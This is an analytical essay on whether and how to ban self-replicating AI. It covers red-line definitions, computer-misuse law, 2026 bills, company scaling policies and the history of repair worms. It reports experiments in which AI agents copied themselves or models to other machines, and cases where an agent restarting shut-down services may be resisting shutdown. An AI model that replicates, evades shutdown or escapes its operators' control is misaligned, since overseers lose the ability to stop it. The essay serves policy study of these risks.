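Advocates of red lines often pick self-replication because it seems clearer than the alternatives. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by civil society authors on the policy site OECD.AI, compares it with power-seeking, which the Beijing statement also prohibits. An assistant that obtains more computing power to finish a harmless job is increasing its power in some sense, but it is hard to say when the increase becomes undue. The article suggests that self-replication "might be more amenable" to a technical definition because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. It proposes starting with definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable cases, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them.

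The experiments already provide many case studies. The ban would clearly cover an agent that sends its weights and harness to a stranger's computer, and would clearly not cover a web shop's control program that starts extra copies of the shop. The less clear cases include the Claude agents that installed Qwen's weights, the weaker hosts in Toronto that received only a harness, and AgentWorm's text messages. In each case, a machine began to run a new program or follow new instructions, and an inspector can look for that event and count it. Power-seeking has no comparable event, so the OECD.AI comparison is correct.

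The definition of autonomous self-replication covers a system copying or improving itself without human approval, but the meanings of "itself", "improving" and "approval" are all disputed. Under the Beijing wording, a Claude agent that installed Qwen would have broken the rule only if Qwen's abilities were similar to or greater than Claude's, so a strong agent that installed a much weaker model might not break it.

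A second test by Liu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to judge whether copying was approved. An automated process periodically shut down some of the services an agent was running to free resources. An agent that starts a replacement may be doing its job or resisting shutdown. Ordinary cluster software also restarts stopped services, and nobody regards that as a red line. Even when the researchers know exactly how many copies there are and where each one is, they still have to check the agent's instructions to decide whether it did anything wrong.

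"Improving" is a vaguer term than "copying", and both the Beijing statement and the Global Call's example put the two in the same sentence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, reports that "improving" is so broad it might include a compiler optimisation, an automatic step that makes a program run faster. A rule on copying would be clearer if it were written separately.

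The OECD.AI paper also tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. Running a second copy will often have that effect, so self-replication is largely a special case of power-seeking under this definition. It differs from other cases in that people can see it happen, which is a decent reason to regulate it first but does not make it the most dangerous case.

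### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that copying multiplies errors, that copies can become impossible for anyone to shut down, that they use machines without the owners' consent, and that a simple rule is easier to uphold than one with exceptions.

The Morris worm supports the premise about errors, since one bad estimate by a graduate student ended up on thousands of machines. An opponent can reply that automatic updates also spread a single mistake to many computers, and nobody wants to ban updates. But an update's publisher can usually send a correction by the same route, which Morris could not do. If that is the relevant difference, the premise supports requiring that corrections can always reach every copy. It supports a complete ban only if nobody can build a dependable route for corrections. Evidence that such a route can be built is mixed, since the stop message got through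 at Xerox, but the Morris worm jammed the network that the repairs had to cross.

The premise about shutdown matters most to people who fear a permanent loss of control. Air and colleagues write that once an agent leaves the machines it started on and begins to replicate, "there is no single off switch". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that a developer could no longer monitor the model's use or turn off its servers, and that copies that avoid detection or resist interference would displace the rest through natural selection. Suppose two variants copy themselves equally fast, but owners remove 20% of the first and 10% of the second each day. The ratio of the second to the first then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 a day, or about 34 in 30 days.

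Selection requires inherited differences. Exact copies of a model have the same weights, but they could differ in their harnesses or notes. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes that made later copies more successful, so some useful changes do pass from one copy to the next.

The obvious objection to a ban is that no experiment has shown an AI agent surviving a serious attempt to remove it. Owners have cleaned up after worms before, and a program that needs a graphics processor and tens of gigabytes can run on fewer machines. Defenders of a ban can answer that conclusive evidence would come only after copies had survived every attempt to remove them, when a ban would be useless. That answer supports banning release onto the open Internet, but not banning experiments on isolated networks, which are the safest way to find out how long copies survive. A ban on all development of such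 systems would have stopped the Toronto experiment.

Owners' consent is a much weaker argument for the ban. A hostile worm wrongs owners by trespassing on their machines, as does an intruder who leaves no copy behind. Copying a program onto one's own machines wrongs nobody. The World Economic Forum list has a separate entry on breaking into computers, and criminal law already covers it. Once a rule forbids every break-in, a ban on copying mainly adds a prohibition on copying with the owner's consent.

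Supporters of the ban can argue that a person who consents to one copy of a program has not consented to the further copies it makes, or to its using their machine to reach their neighbours' machines. They can also argue that a program that spreads within minutes leaves no time to get each owner's consent. These arguments count against relying on the vague consent people give to software updates, but they don't apply where one company owns every machine the program can reach.

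A ban without exceptions has the advantage of simplicity. A former researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The researcher was discussing AI that does AI research, but the remark applies equally to AI that copies itself. Such a ban will sometimes forbid something useful, but it leaves no room to argue for exceptions. It also makes inspection easier, because finding a self-spreading AI program in a government laboratory would be evidence of a violation. If defenders and armies were allowed to have these programs, inspectors would have to establish what each one was for, and its owner could always claim a permitted purpose.

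However, the prohibitions that campaigners admire also have exceptions. The Global Call cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The convention still lets states keep toxic chemicals for purposes such as medicine, research and protection against attack. Supporters of a simple rule might reply that inspectors can weigh chemicals and watch them burn, whereas a government can secretly keep a copy of a program it claims to have deleted. That is true, and it is a reason to allow fewer exceptions for software than for chemicals. But even a ban with no listed exceptions has to allow cloud services. If the drafters do not list them as an exception, they will have to exclude them in the definition of what is banned, where fewer people will notice.

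Criminals will ignore any rule. Russell conceded in 2023 that his safety requirements did not deal with people who deliberately deploy unsafe systems, and that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible". He suggested that computers might one day run only programs that come with a proof of safety. He still held this view in November 2026, when he proposed an unremovable lock built into chips, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). Until such hardware exists, a ban mainly restrains the people who obey it, including any defenders who might want to use a worm. It would still be worth having if the larger danger came from careless companies. Air and colleagues distinguish worms that people launch on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and a ban on developers does much more about the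 agents than about the worms.

### Whether the lines are clear, or red

Some critics of the Global Call say its proposed limits are unclear and do not qualify as red lines. To them, a red line is a threshold that everyone can recognise and that triggers drastic action when crossed. They say the campaign instead lists bad things that AI might do and asks governments to forbid them, as any regulation does. They see no natural threshold for self-replication in particular, because models just keep getting better at the tests.

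Palisade's results support this. Claude Opus improved with each version tested, and the results don't show where the capability begins. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, there is a very large gap between doing well on benchmarks and posing a serious danger, and progress comes unevenly, through many small improvements.

A more precise red line may also fail to cover the risk it is meant to prevent. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk behind it. For example, a ban on transferring weights between machines is concrete, but the downloads from Hugging Face would not have violated it.

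Supporters of the campaign reply that an arbitrary threshold can still be useful. Aviation regulators set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure, and although they could have chosen a limit ten times higher or lower, it matters more that they chose one and enforce it. That seems a sufficient answer for rules on capabilities, where somebody has to pick a number. Rules on behaviour hardly need this defence, because whether a working copy is running on another machine is a yes-or-no question. The dispute there is over who approved the copy.

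The complaint that the proposed red lines are not absolute is harder to dismiss. The Global Call defines red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", yet its example on replication allows replication with authorisation. The definition and the example are consistent if the prohibition covers only unauthorised replication. The strictness of the ban then depends on how hard authorisation is to get, and the result looks more like a licensing scheme than like the ban on chemical weapons.

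The organisers deliberately left the wording to diplomats and scientists, and asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. In September 2026 more than 27 heads of state and government signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It calls for AI to remain under human control and cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities. Three days later, CeSIA and The Future Society, which run the Global Call, and AI Safety Connect welcomed it in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) and urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds. Their most urgent request was now a limit on AI that improves itself, and the statement does not mention copying.

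### The burden of proof

Russell answers doubts about whether anyone could comply by saying that compliance is the developers' problem. Providers of nuclear power stations, aircraft and medicines must show that these meet safety criteria before anyone may sell or operate them. "If that's not possible, so be it," Russell told the senators. He also said that, according to food safety experts, sandwiches are subject to far more regulations than AI.

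The OECD.AI article asks whether developers of current language models could prove that their systems will not cross a red line, and answers, "probably they cannot". Nobody can trace in enough detail why a model produces a given output. Even if somebody could, the article predicts that the analysis would show that the model would cross the line, because it learned by imitating people, who try to preserve themselves. The article would still require developers to provide the proof. It argues that a nuclear operator has to demonstrate an extremely low probability of failure even if it does not yet know how to design such a plant, because the required level of safety depends on what people need protection from, not on what engineers can currently achieve.

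They are surely right that a company should not be excused from showing that its product is safe because it is unable to. But the comparison with other industries supports a weaker requirement than proof. Nuclear regulators accept a small probability of failure, and medicines regulators accept known side effects when the benefits outweigh them. The Beijing signatories would accept rigorous testing, and the World Economic Forum contributors suggest a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Russell, however, asked for proofs in December 2023. If proof were the standard, no developer could now release a general-purpose agent able to run commands on other machines, so a ban on self-replication would also shut down most of the AI agent business.

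Russell would probably not count that as an objection, since he argued that such rules would push developers to research how to make AI predictable and controllable. Still, many people would sign a ban on self-replicating AI but not on the agents they use at work, so a campaign intended to ban those agents should say so.

The burden of proof is hardest to meet for open-weight models. Russell's December statement would require every copy of an open-source system to carry a regulator's off switch, but it also describes removing the safeguards from such models as "trivially easy". Anyone who can do that can presumably remove the off switch too. A developer cannot prove how a model will behave after strangers have altered it, so a strict burden of proof would in practice prohibit publishing the weights of any model capable enough to copy itself.

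### Three positions

Some people want a ban with no exceptions. Russell's 2023 texts and the Forum's entry on self-replication appear to take this position, and the Beijing statement comes close because it uses the word "assistance". The best arguments for a total ban are that the software's spread could be irreversible and that inspectors could check compliance more easily. But the ban would also prevent research on isolated networks, unless the drafters exempted it, and the use of any worm that could repair machines faster than people can.

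Others would allow exceptions with prior approval, as the Global Call's example and Russell's remark in Hong Kong both imply. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that prohibitions should require authorisation in advance rather than punish people after an incident, and that each list of prohibitions needs to be justified in the setting where it applies. The second point contradicts the Forum's view that a red line should ideally be the same everywhere.

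*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how prior approval might work. The organisation that deploys an agent writes a replication policy that must meet a legal minimum. Software checks each proposed copy against the policy before the agent can make it. Each copy is registered when it is made and shut down when it has finished its task. The checks are automated because agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to decide case by case. A person therefore approves only the policy, which the Beijing signatories would be unlikely to accept as human assistance. The scheme also relies on copies having to obtain computing power, money and data through channels that the software controls, but a copy on a hijacked machine already has computing power.

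The remaining position is to regulate harm without restricting copying. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) supports it with the finding that models with identical success rates at replication can differ greatly in how riskily they behave. The Beijing statement takes roughly this approach to cyberattacks, prohibiting only those that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A law of this kind would punish break-ins and damage without having to define when an AI has copied "itself", and it suits cloud services well.

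Regulating only harm works very poorly for a program that nobody can recall. Fines and liability work when there is somebody to punish and the damage is limited, and the OECD.AI article argues that they cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control. A legislature could still regulate only harm while copies stay on the operator's own machines, and require prior approval for any program whose copies could leave them.

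## Existing law, pending bills and company policies

Criminal law rarely mentions copying, but it already prohibits most hostile self-propagation, because a worm that spreads to strangers' machines has to enter or damage them without permission, and both are crimes. Copying onto machines whose owners agree is generally legal. Newer rules written for AI mention replication, but so far they require developers to assess it and do not prohibit it.

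### Computer misuse laws

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which appears in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014), it protects federal computers, bank computers and computers connected to the Internet, which now means almost any machine a worm could reach. The offence that best fits a worm is knowingly sending a program or command that "intentionally" causes damage "without authorization". Intentionally entering a computer without authorisation is also an offence if it causes damage, whether the intruder caused the damage recklessly or without fault. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so a copy that ties up a stranger's graphics processor would probably qualify.

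Morris was convicted under an earlier version of this law. He argued that he had not meant to cause harm, but the Second Circuit held that the government only had to prove he meant to enter the computers, so misjudging how fast the copies would pile up was no defence. Today, intentionally damaging ten or more computers within a year can bring up to ten years in prison, even if the cost to each owner is trivial.

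The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and also unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing one. Its definition of "unauthorised" is the clearest of the three laws. An act is unauthorised if the person doing it is not responsible for the computer and does not have consent from someone who is. The consent must cover the act itself, so an owner who lets an agent log in has not necessarily agreed to let it install a copy.

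The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty with some 80 parties, requires each party to criminalise intentionally accessing a computer, damaging data or seriously hindering a system "without right". It does not bind individuals directly.

The table applies these laws to cases from the earlier sections and a few simple variants.

| Case | Did the host's owner agree? | Likely legal position |
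|---|---|---|
| A company's agent copies itself across servers the company rents | Yes, by contract | Lawful |
| Palisade's chain through four countries | Yes, the researchers had rented and set up the machines | Lawful |
| A hospital releases a repair worm on its own network | Yes | Lawful until it reaches somebody else's device |
| A criminal tells an agent to spread to strangers' machines | No | Criminal |
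| An agent spreads to strangers' machines and nobody told it to | No | Unclear, because the offences require a person's intent or knowledge |
| US police enter machines under a warrant | No, but a court did | Exempt from the CFAA |

Copying is lawful with the owner's permission, no matter how many copies are made or whether they can copy themselves again. None of the three laws limits the number of copying steps between the original and any descendant, or requires anyone to be able to stop the program. A company could lawfully release a worm with no emergency stop on 10,000 of its own machines.

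In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, so misusing parts they are allowed to enter does not count. If an agent with a valid login starts 20 copies of itself against company policy, that is probably not an access offence in the US. The company can still discipline whoever ran the agent, and a cloud provider can close the account.

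AgentWorm, the worm made of text messages, fits the CFAA's damage offence better than it fits most definitions of replication, and a prosecutor would not have to decide whether the AI had copied "itself". The offence applies to sending "information" and commands as well as programs, and rewriting another person's agent so that it works for somebody else looks like an impairment of its integrity.

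Writing a worm is mostly legal too. The CFAA has no general offence of creating one. UK law prohibits making a tool intending it to be used for a computer misuse offence, and supplying one believing it is likely to be used that way. The Budapest Convention has a similar article, which exempts authorised testing and protection. The Toronto researchers would have faced little risk under such a law because they ran their worm on their own isolated network, though publishing the code would have been riskier.

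### When nobody intended the copying

These laws were written for people who break into computers. If an agent breaks into a stranger's machine while pursuing a harmless goal, the entry is unauthorised, but the operator may not have intended it or known about it. A prosecutor could try to show recklessness, but the CFAA's reckless-damage offence still requires the entry to be intentional. Morris knew that his program would enter other people's computers, whereas a person who asks an agent to translate code does not know that it will release a worm.

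Civil liability fills part of this gap. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has described circumstances in which businesses could be liable under English private law for unintended harm from AI. Employers might be liable for their employees' use of AI, and manufacturers might be liable under product liability rules that do not require fault. The CFAA also lets victims sue, but it excludes claims for negligent design of software, so a victim who blames an AI developer's carelessness would have to rely on other law.

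A specific rule on AI replication would add most here, because it could impose a duty on careless developers and operators without requiring proof of intent.

### The exception for government

Subsection (f) of the CFAA exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a US law enforcement or intelligence agency. The exemption covers state and local law enforcement as well as federal, so a county sheriff's office qualifies along with the FBI. It does not cover foreign police forces or private companies defending their own networks against attackers. The subsection does not name the armed forces, whose operations depend partly on other rules.

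The exception only removes an offence, so an agency still needs authority from another source, such as a statute or the kind of warrant used to clean up infected machines. The exception also does not change other countries' laws. If an American agency's program copied itself to a machine in Finland, the people responsible could still have broken Finnish law.

Subsection (f) is a very incomplete model for a permitted exception. It specifies who may act and for what broad purpose, but not how many copies the program may make, which machines it may enter, when it must stop or who checks afterwards. A court can add such limits to a warrant, but subsection (f) does not require them, and intelligence work may never come before a judge.

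Other countries make similar exceptions in different ways. The UK Act preserves investigators' powers under other laws, including warrants to interfere with equipment. According to the explanatory report to the Budapest Convention, the treaty's offences do not cover conduct under lawful government authority. A ban without exceptions on self-propagating AI would therefore require these governments to give up a freedom they have reserved for themselves.

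### Rules written for AI

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists "risks from models of making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" among those that need attention, but recitals explain a law and create no duties of their own. The Act's list of prohibited practices does not include replication. A binding article requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

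The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, spells out this duty in more detail. The code is voluntary, but a provider that signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act. Signatories must assess the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the code lists self-replication as one possible source of that risk. They must also report quickly if a model copies its own weights out of the company's control. The Act and the code require assessment, mitigation and reporting, but a provider that judged the remaining risk acceptable could still release a model able to replicate.

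The Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Europe has its own government exception.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not mention replication. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. One such risk is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only where it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report certain safety incidents to the state, including the theft or escape of a model's weights when it results in death or injury. This part of the incident definition would not cover a model that copied itself to a rented server and caused no harm.

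Both laws also set thresholds for the amount of computing used in training, and these exclude many of the models that have replicated in experiments. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's law starts at 10<sup>26</sup>. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A 27-billion-parameter model, the size that completed Palisade's four-country chain, would therefore have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold and about 617 trillion to reach the Californian one. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below both thresholds, though the Commission could still designate the model individually under the EU law.

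A high training-compute threshold makes sense for risks that only the largest models pose. A regulator looking for models likely to copy themselves would do better to test them in a good harness than to count the operations used to train them.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued by a national standards committee in September 2024, also warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. The framework is guidance and does not prohibit replication. China's criminal law, however, prohibits deliberately making and spreading viruses and other destructive programs, if the consequences are serious. Because the offence depends on what a program does to computers, it would cover a destructive AI worm but not an agent that copied itself harmlessly.

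### The bills of 2026

Legislators have proposed much stricter laws, mostly aimed at superintelligence or at AI that improves itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office of his bill with Greg Casar, lists subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as dangerous capabilities but does not mention replication. According to an opinion article in Reason, the bill would outlaw any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One trait is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill would therefore ban an agent that breaks into other machines, whether or not it copies itself to them.

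Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until a new agency approves them. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary of the bill that Khanna shared with CNBC. The article does not mention replication either, although the agency would set controls to stop models "escaping labs and roaming the internet". Khanna consulted Palisade Research, among others, so the omission is unlikely to be due to a lack of advisers who knew about the experiments.

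The UK proposal is the most detailed of the three. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted it, published the text as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which does not contain the word "replication". But Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the bill in September, warned in his speech of an AI capable of "replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down".

The draft instead regulates some of the skills that replication requires. It lists four "precursor skills", including the ability to gain unauthorised access to computers and to obtain enough money to pay for infrastructure, both without meaningful human direction. Ministers could add other skills, and could easily add replication. Deliberate work to materially improve a listed skill would be a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Doing that work as a by-product of other research would be no defence.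 A British team that built a harness like the one in Toronto, to learn how to stop such worms, could face prosecution.

Unlike most laws in this section, the draft also binds the Crown, so British police and intelligence services would get no exemption like the one in the CFAA. The bill is unlikely to take effect soon. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support it but is exploring narrower measures.

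The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, does not mention replication. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. Its list of loss-of-control scenarios includes a model gaining access to its own weights without permission, but if the model then copied itself elsewhere, shutting it down on the company's servers would not stop the copy. Russell's 2023 proposal was better on this point because it called for a shutdown mechanism that also worked on copies.

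Three other American bills come closer to the subject:

- The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Josh Hawley, would create a federal testing programme and bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part. A plan for Congress would have to analyse the test results, including any "self-replication capabilities". The bill requires assessment, and a system that replicated well in the tests could still go on sale.
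- Brad Sherman's bill would pay for research into monitoring AI systems for self-replication and preventing it, according to the Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*.
- Senate bill S. 4656, published on govinfo, counts it as an incident when a model "autonomously attempts to exfiltrate" its weights. An attempt is enough, and nobody has to be hurt, so this definition would catch escapes much earlier than California's.

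Legislators have probably paid more attention to self-improvement because it seems the bigger danger, and they may well be right.

### What AI companies promise

Anthropic and OpenAI treated replication as a threshold before any government did. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. It required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, if a model showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, tracked a category called "model autonomy", which included the ability to survive and replicate outside the company's control.

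Both companies then gave replication lower priority. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a "checkpoint", based on whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic would further evaluate a model that reached the checkpoint, but would not automatically change its safeguards. The formal thresholds for autonomy now concerned AI that does AI research. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds, according to Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*.

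In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the autonomy category and made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a research category, meaning a risk it would study but not use to decide whether to release a model. It justified the change with general criteria, under which a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either too sudden or too lasting to remedy. Risks that did not yet meet these criteria were research categories. OpenAI defined severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

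There is a reasonable argument for this, since a copy does no great harm by existing, and most of the ways it could do harm involve hacking or AI research, which both companies kept tracking. The argument is weaker than it was in 2025 because Palisade and the Toronto team have since shown that replication is plausible and can be measured. A test for hacking alone will also miss part of the risk, because a copy that nobody can switch off is a lasting problem even if its hacking skills are ordinary.

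Live in the Future suggests that companies had a commercial motive for weakening their safeguards, since customers pay for the same skills that replication needs. The skills do overlap, and the companies may have had commercial reasons, but the article's timeline is poor evidence of them. It claims that the safeguards came down "in near-perfect lockstep" as the capability rose, yet Anthropic made its first change in October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4, which had a 6% success rate in Palisade's test. The article also estimates a success rate of about 40% for late 2025, when Palisade measured 16% for Opus 4.5.

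California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and lets the state fine them up to $1 million per violation. Developers choose most of the thresholds in these frameworks, so California cannot penalise a company for failing to apply a replication threshold if its framework has none. A company that signed the EU code, however, must consider replication regardless of its own policy.

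## Defensive exceptions: software that spreads in order to repair

A company may already release a worm on its own machines if it stays there. People have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone has a good reason to do this. The usual proposal is a repair worm, which enters a vulnerable machine, removes any hostile program, fixes the flaw and copies itself to the next machine. Defenders need an exception to a ban on self-propagation only if such a worm can make repairs that ordinary updates cannot.

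### Cohen's case for benevolent viruses

Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first experiments with computer viruses in 1983, complained in a 1991 paper that "we have not adequately considered the potential for beneficial uses" (quoted in Zandi, *Computer Virus*, 2014). His main example was the maintenance virus, which copies itself around a network to delete old files, free disk space and check for errors.

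Fred Cohen argued in Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen* that self-spreading repair programs only do what administrators would otherwise do by hand, and save further work by distributing themselves. IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes his more ambitious proposal for programs that move around a network and use more machines as they need them, so that the software lasts even as hardware is added and removed.

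Cohen thought it unethical to claim that no benevolent viruses exist, because researchers had published examples. Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, replied in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* that the two sides were using different definitions. Cohen's mathematical definition is so broad that it includes a disk-copying program stored on the disk it copies, so useful viruses in that sense certainly exist. But most people use "virus" to mean a program that spreads without asking, and a useful disk copier is not evidence that such a program would be beneficial.

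### Bontchev's twelve objections

Bontchev asked members of an online forum on computer viruses why they disliked the idea of a beneficial virus. He sorted their answers into twelve objections and worked out what a program would have to do to meet each one.

| Objection | The worry | Bontchev's condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | | |
| Control | Nobody can predict where the program will go | It copies itself only to machines whose owners have sent a signed invitation |
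| Recognition | Antivirus software cannot tell good viruses from bad ones | It proves its identity and leaves other programs unmodified |
| Wasted resources | Copies use up disk space, memory and time | One copy per machine, at a negligible cost compared with the benefit |
| Bugs | The author cannot recall faulty copies | Signed updates and stop messages reach every copy |
| Compatibility | It may break other software or interrupt urgent work | It is self-contained, and the owner reads its specifications before inviting it |
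| Effectiveness | An ordinary program could do the same job | People use it only for jobs that copying does better |
| **Ethical and legal** | | |
| Unauthorised changes | It alters other people's data | It changes nothing without the owner's invitation |
| Copyright and support | Makers may refuse to support software that a virus has modified | It leaves other companies' programs alone |
| Misuse | Attackers can adapt it to carry harmful code | Program and machine authenticate each other, and the program never breaks in |
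| Responsibility | Malicious authors will call their work research | No easy solution, though laws and public condemnation would help |
| **Psychological** | | |
| Trust | Users feel that they have lost control of their machines | Users can see a full record of what it did and remove it easily |
| Bad name | People reject anything called a virus | Call it something else |

Most of these conditions depend on the invitation. In Bontchev's scheme, a company places its program in public repositories and publishes the program's cryptographic key. An administrator who wants the program posts a signed invitation that specifies the program, the site and how to enter the site. The nearest repository sends a copy, and the copy and the site check each other's signatures before installation. If the administrator agrees, the site can then send copies to other sites that have posted invitations.

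Bontchev rejected the simpler design in which the program arrives and asks for permission. If the program reached a hospital computer that controlled life-critical equipment, the request could delay an urgent task if nobody was there to answer.

Bontchev's scheme solves the problem of consent, but it leaves little difference between a worm and an ordinary download. An administrator who chooses a program, requests it and receives it from the nearest repository has more or less downloaded it. The hardest objection to meet is therefore effectiveness, since the job must be one that an ordinary program couldn't do as well, and Bontchev conceded that few jobs would qualify. Cohen's maintenance virus did not, because each computer can delete its own temporary files on a schedule, and sending a program around to do it only adds traffic. The virus did check each machine for a special file that served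 as an invitation, but it checked only the file's name, which anybody could copy.

Bontchev did accept one example, an antivirus package for a company with thousands of PCs. When a PC logs in to the network, software on the server checks which version of the package it has and offers a newer one if necessary. The user can refuse, but then cannot use the network. In 2011, WeLiveSecurity's *The good virus white knight or red queen* noted that antivirus updates had come to work roughly this way.

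But Bontchev's package barely counts as self-propagation as defined here. The PCs need not receive the code that does the copying, so the copies on them cannot spread further. Only the optional transfer from server to server would need an exception. So although the package is the most successful "good virus" in the debate, it is mainly evidence for central updating.

### Welchia

On 11 August 2003 a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in July. A week later someone anonymously released a second worm, known as Welchia or Nachi, which used the same flaw and one other. Symantec's *W32.Welchia.Worm To Level 4 Threat* reports that Welchia deleted Blaster's program file from an infected computer, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. It also sent messages to find other active machines.

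Those messages caused most of the trouble. Large companies reported severe disruption on their internal networks, and Symantec complained that Welchia was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. The downloads made things worse because many PCs on one network might fetch the patch at once, as Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explained. The worm also favoured certain ranges of addresses, including those close to its current host. Donelan's *A large-scale view of recent worm attacks* gives this as a reason some networks suffered much more than others.

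Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia nearly stopped Web services on 50,000 US Navy PCs. OODA Loop lists State Department slowdowns at six or more embassies and 14 passport offices. Welchia also infected and shut down cash machines belonging to two financial institutions, according to ATM Marketplace's *Invasion on ATM OS shut down machines in August* (2003). The security researcher Nicholas Weaver wrote in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003) that the Navy's experience should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

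The Navy's case complicates both sides' arguments more than Weaver allowed. The Navy had received Microsoft's patch a month earlier but was still testing it, because earlier patches had caused problems. It was about to install the patch when Welchia arrived, and the captain who spoke for the network said he wished the Navy had acted two days earlier. Testing had made central patching too slow, but the worm skipped that testing. Ken Dunham, a security analyst quoted in InternetNews' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*, warned that a patch can cause all sorts of problems when the administrator does not know about it.

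Welchia did have one limit that worked, which was that it was written to remove itself once 2004 began. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, estimated that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of the infected hosts by then. The worm seems to have removed itself from the rest when they restarted in January, and traffic returned to normal. This is one operator's estimate, but it suggests that the removal date eliminated more copies than four months of human effort. However, the date could not prevent harm in the first week, when the Navy's network seized up.

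### Wifatch, Hajime and BrickerBot

Later repair worms targeted household devices, whose owners rarely install updates and often don't know any exist. Symantec described Linux.Wifatch in October 2015, after it had spread to tens of thousands of routers, cameras and similar devices, mostly by trying weak passwords. The worm removed other malware, switched off the remote-login service it had used to get in, and left a message telling the owner to change the password and update the device.

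Wifatch met more of Bontchev's conditions than Welchia did. Its copies formed a network through which its developers could send updates, and each copy checked a cryptographic signature so that nobody else could control it. But this also gave the anonymous developers continuing access to devices in thousands of homes. Although they had shown no sign of abusing that access, owners had no way to prevent them from doing so later. Resetting a device removed Wifatch but left the device open to other intruders if the owner kept the old password.

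Hajime, which researchers found in October 2016, worked in a similar way. Kaspersky estimated in April 2017 that the worm had reached almost 300,000 devices. It blocked several of the routes that hostile worms used and displayed a signed message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". It existed only in the device's memory, so a restart erased both the worm and its protection. This limit is good for the owner, but it gives the author a reason to keep the worm spreading indefinitely, because every restarted device needs protecting again.

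The Janit0r, the pseudonymous programmer who wrote BrickerBot, decided that insecure devices could not be repaired and destroyed them instead. BrickerBot overwrote a device's storage and cut its network connection so that hostile worms could not use it to attack others. In early 2017, the security company Radware recorded 1,895 BrickerBot attempts on a single decoy device in four days. In April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian telephone company, lost their Internet connections when their modems stopped working, and the Janit0r claimed responsibility. He later claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices in total, a figure that nobody else could confirm.

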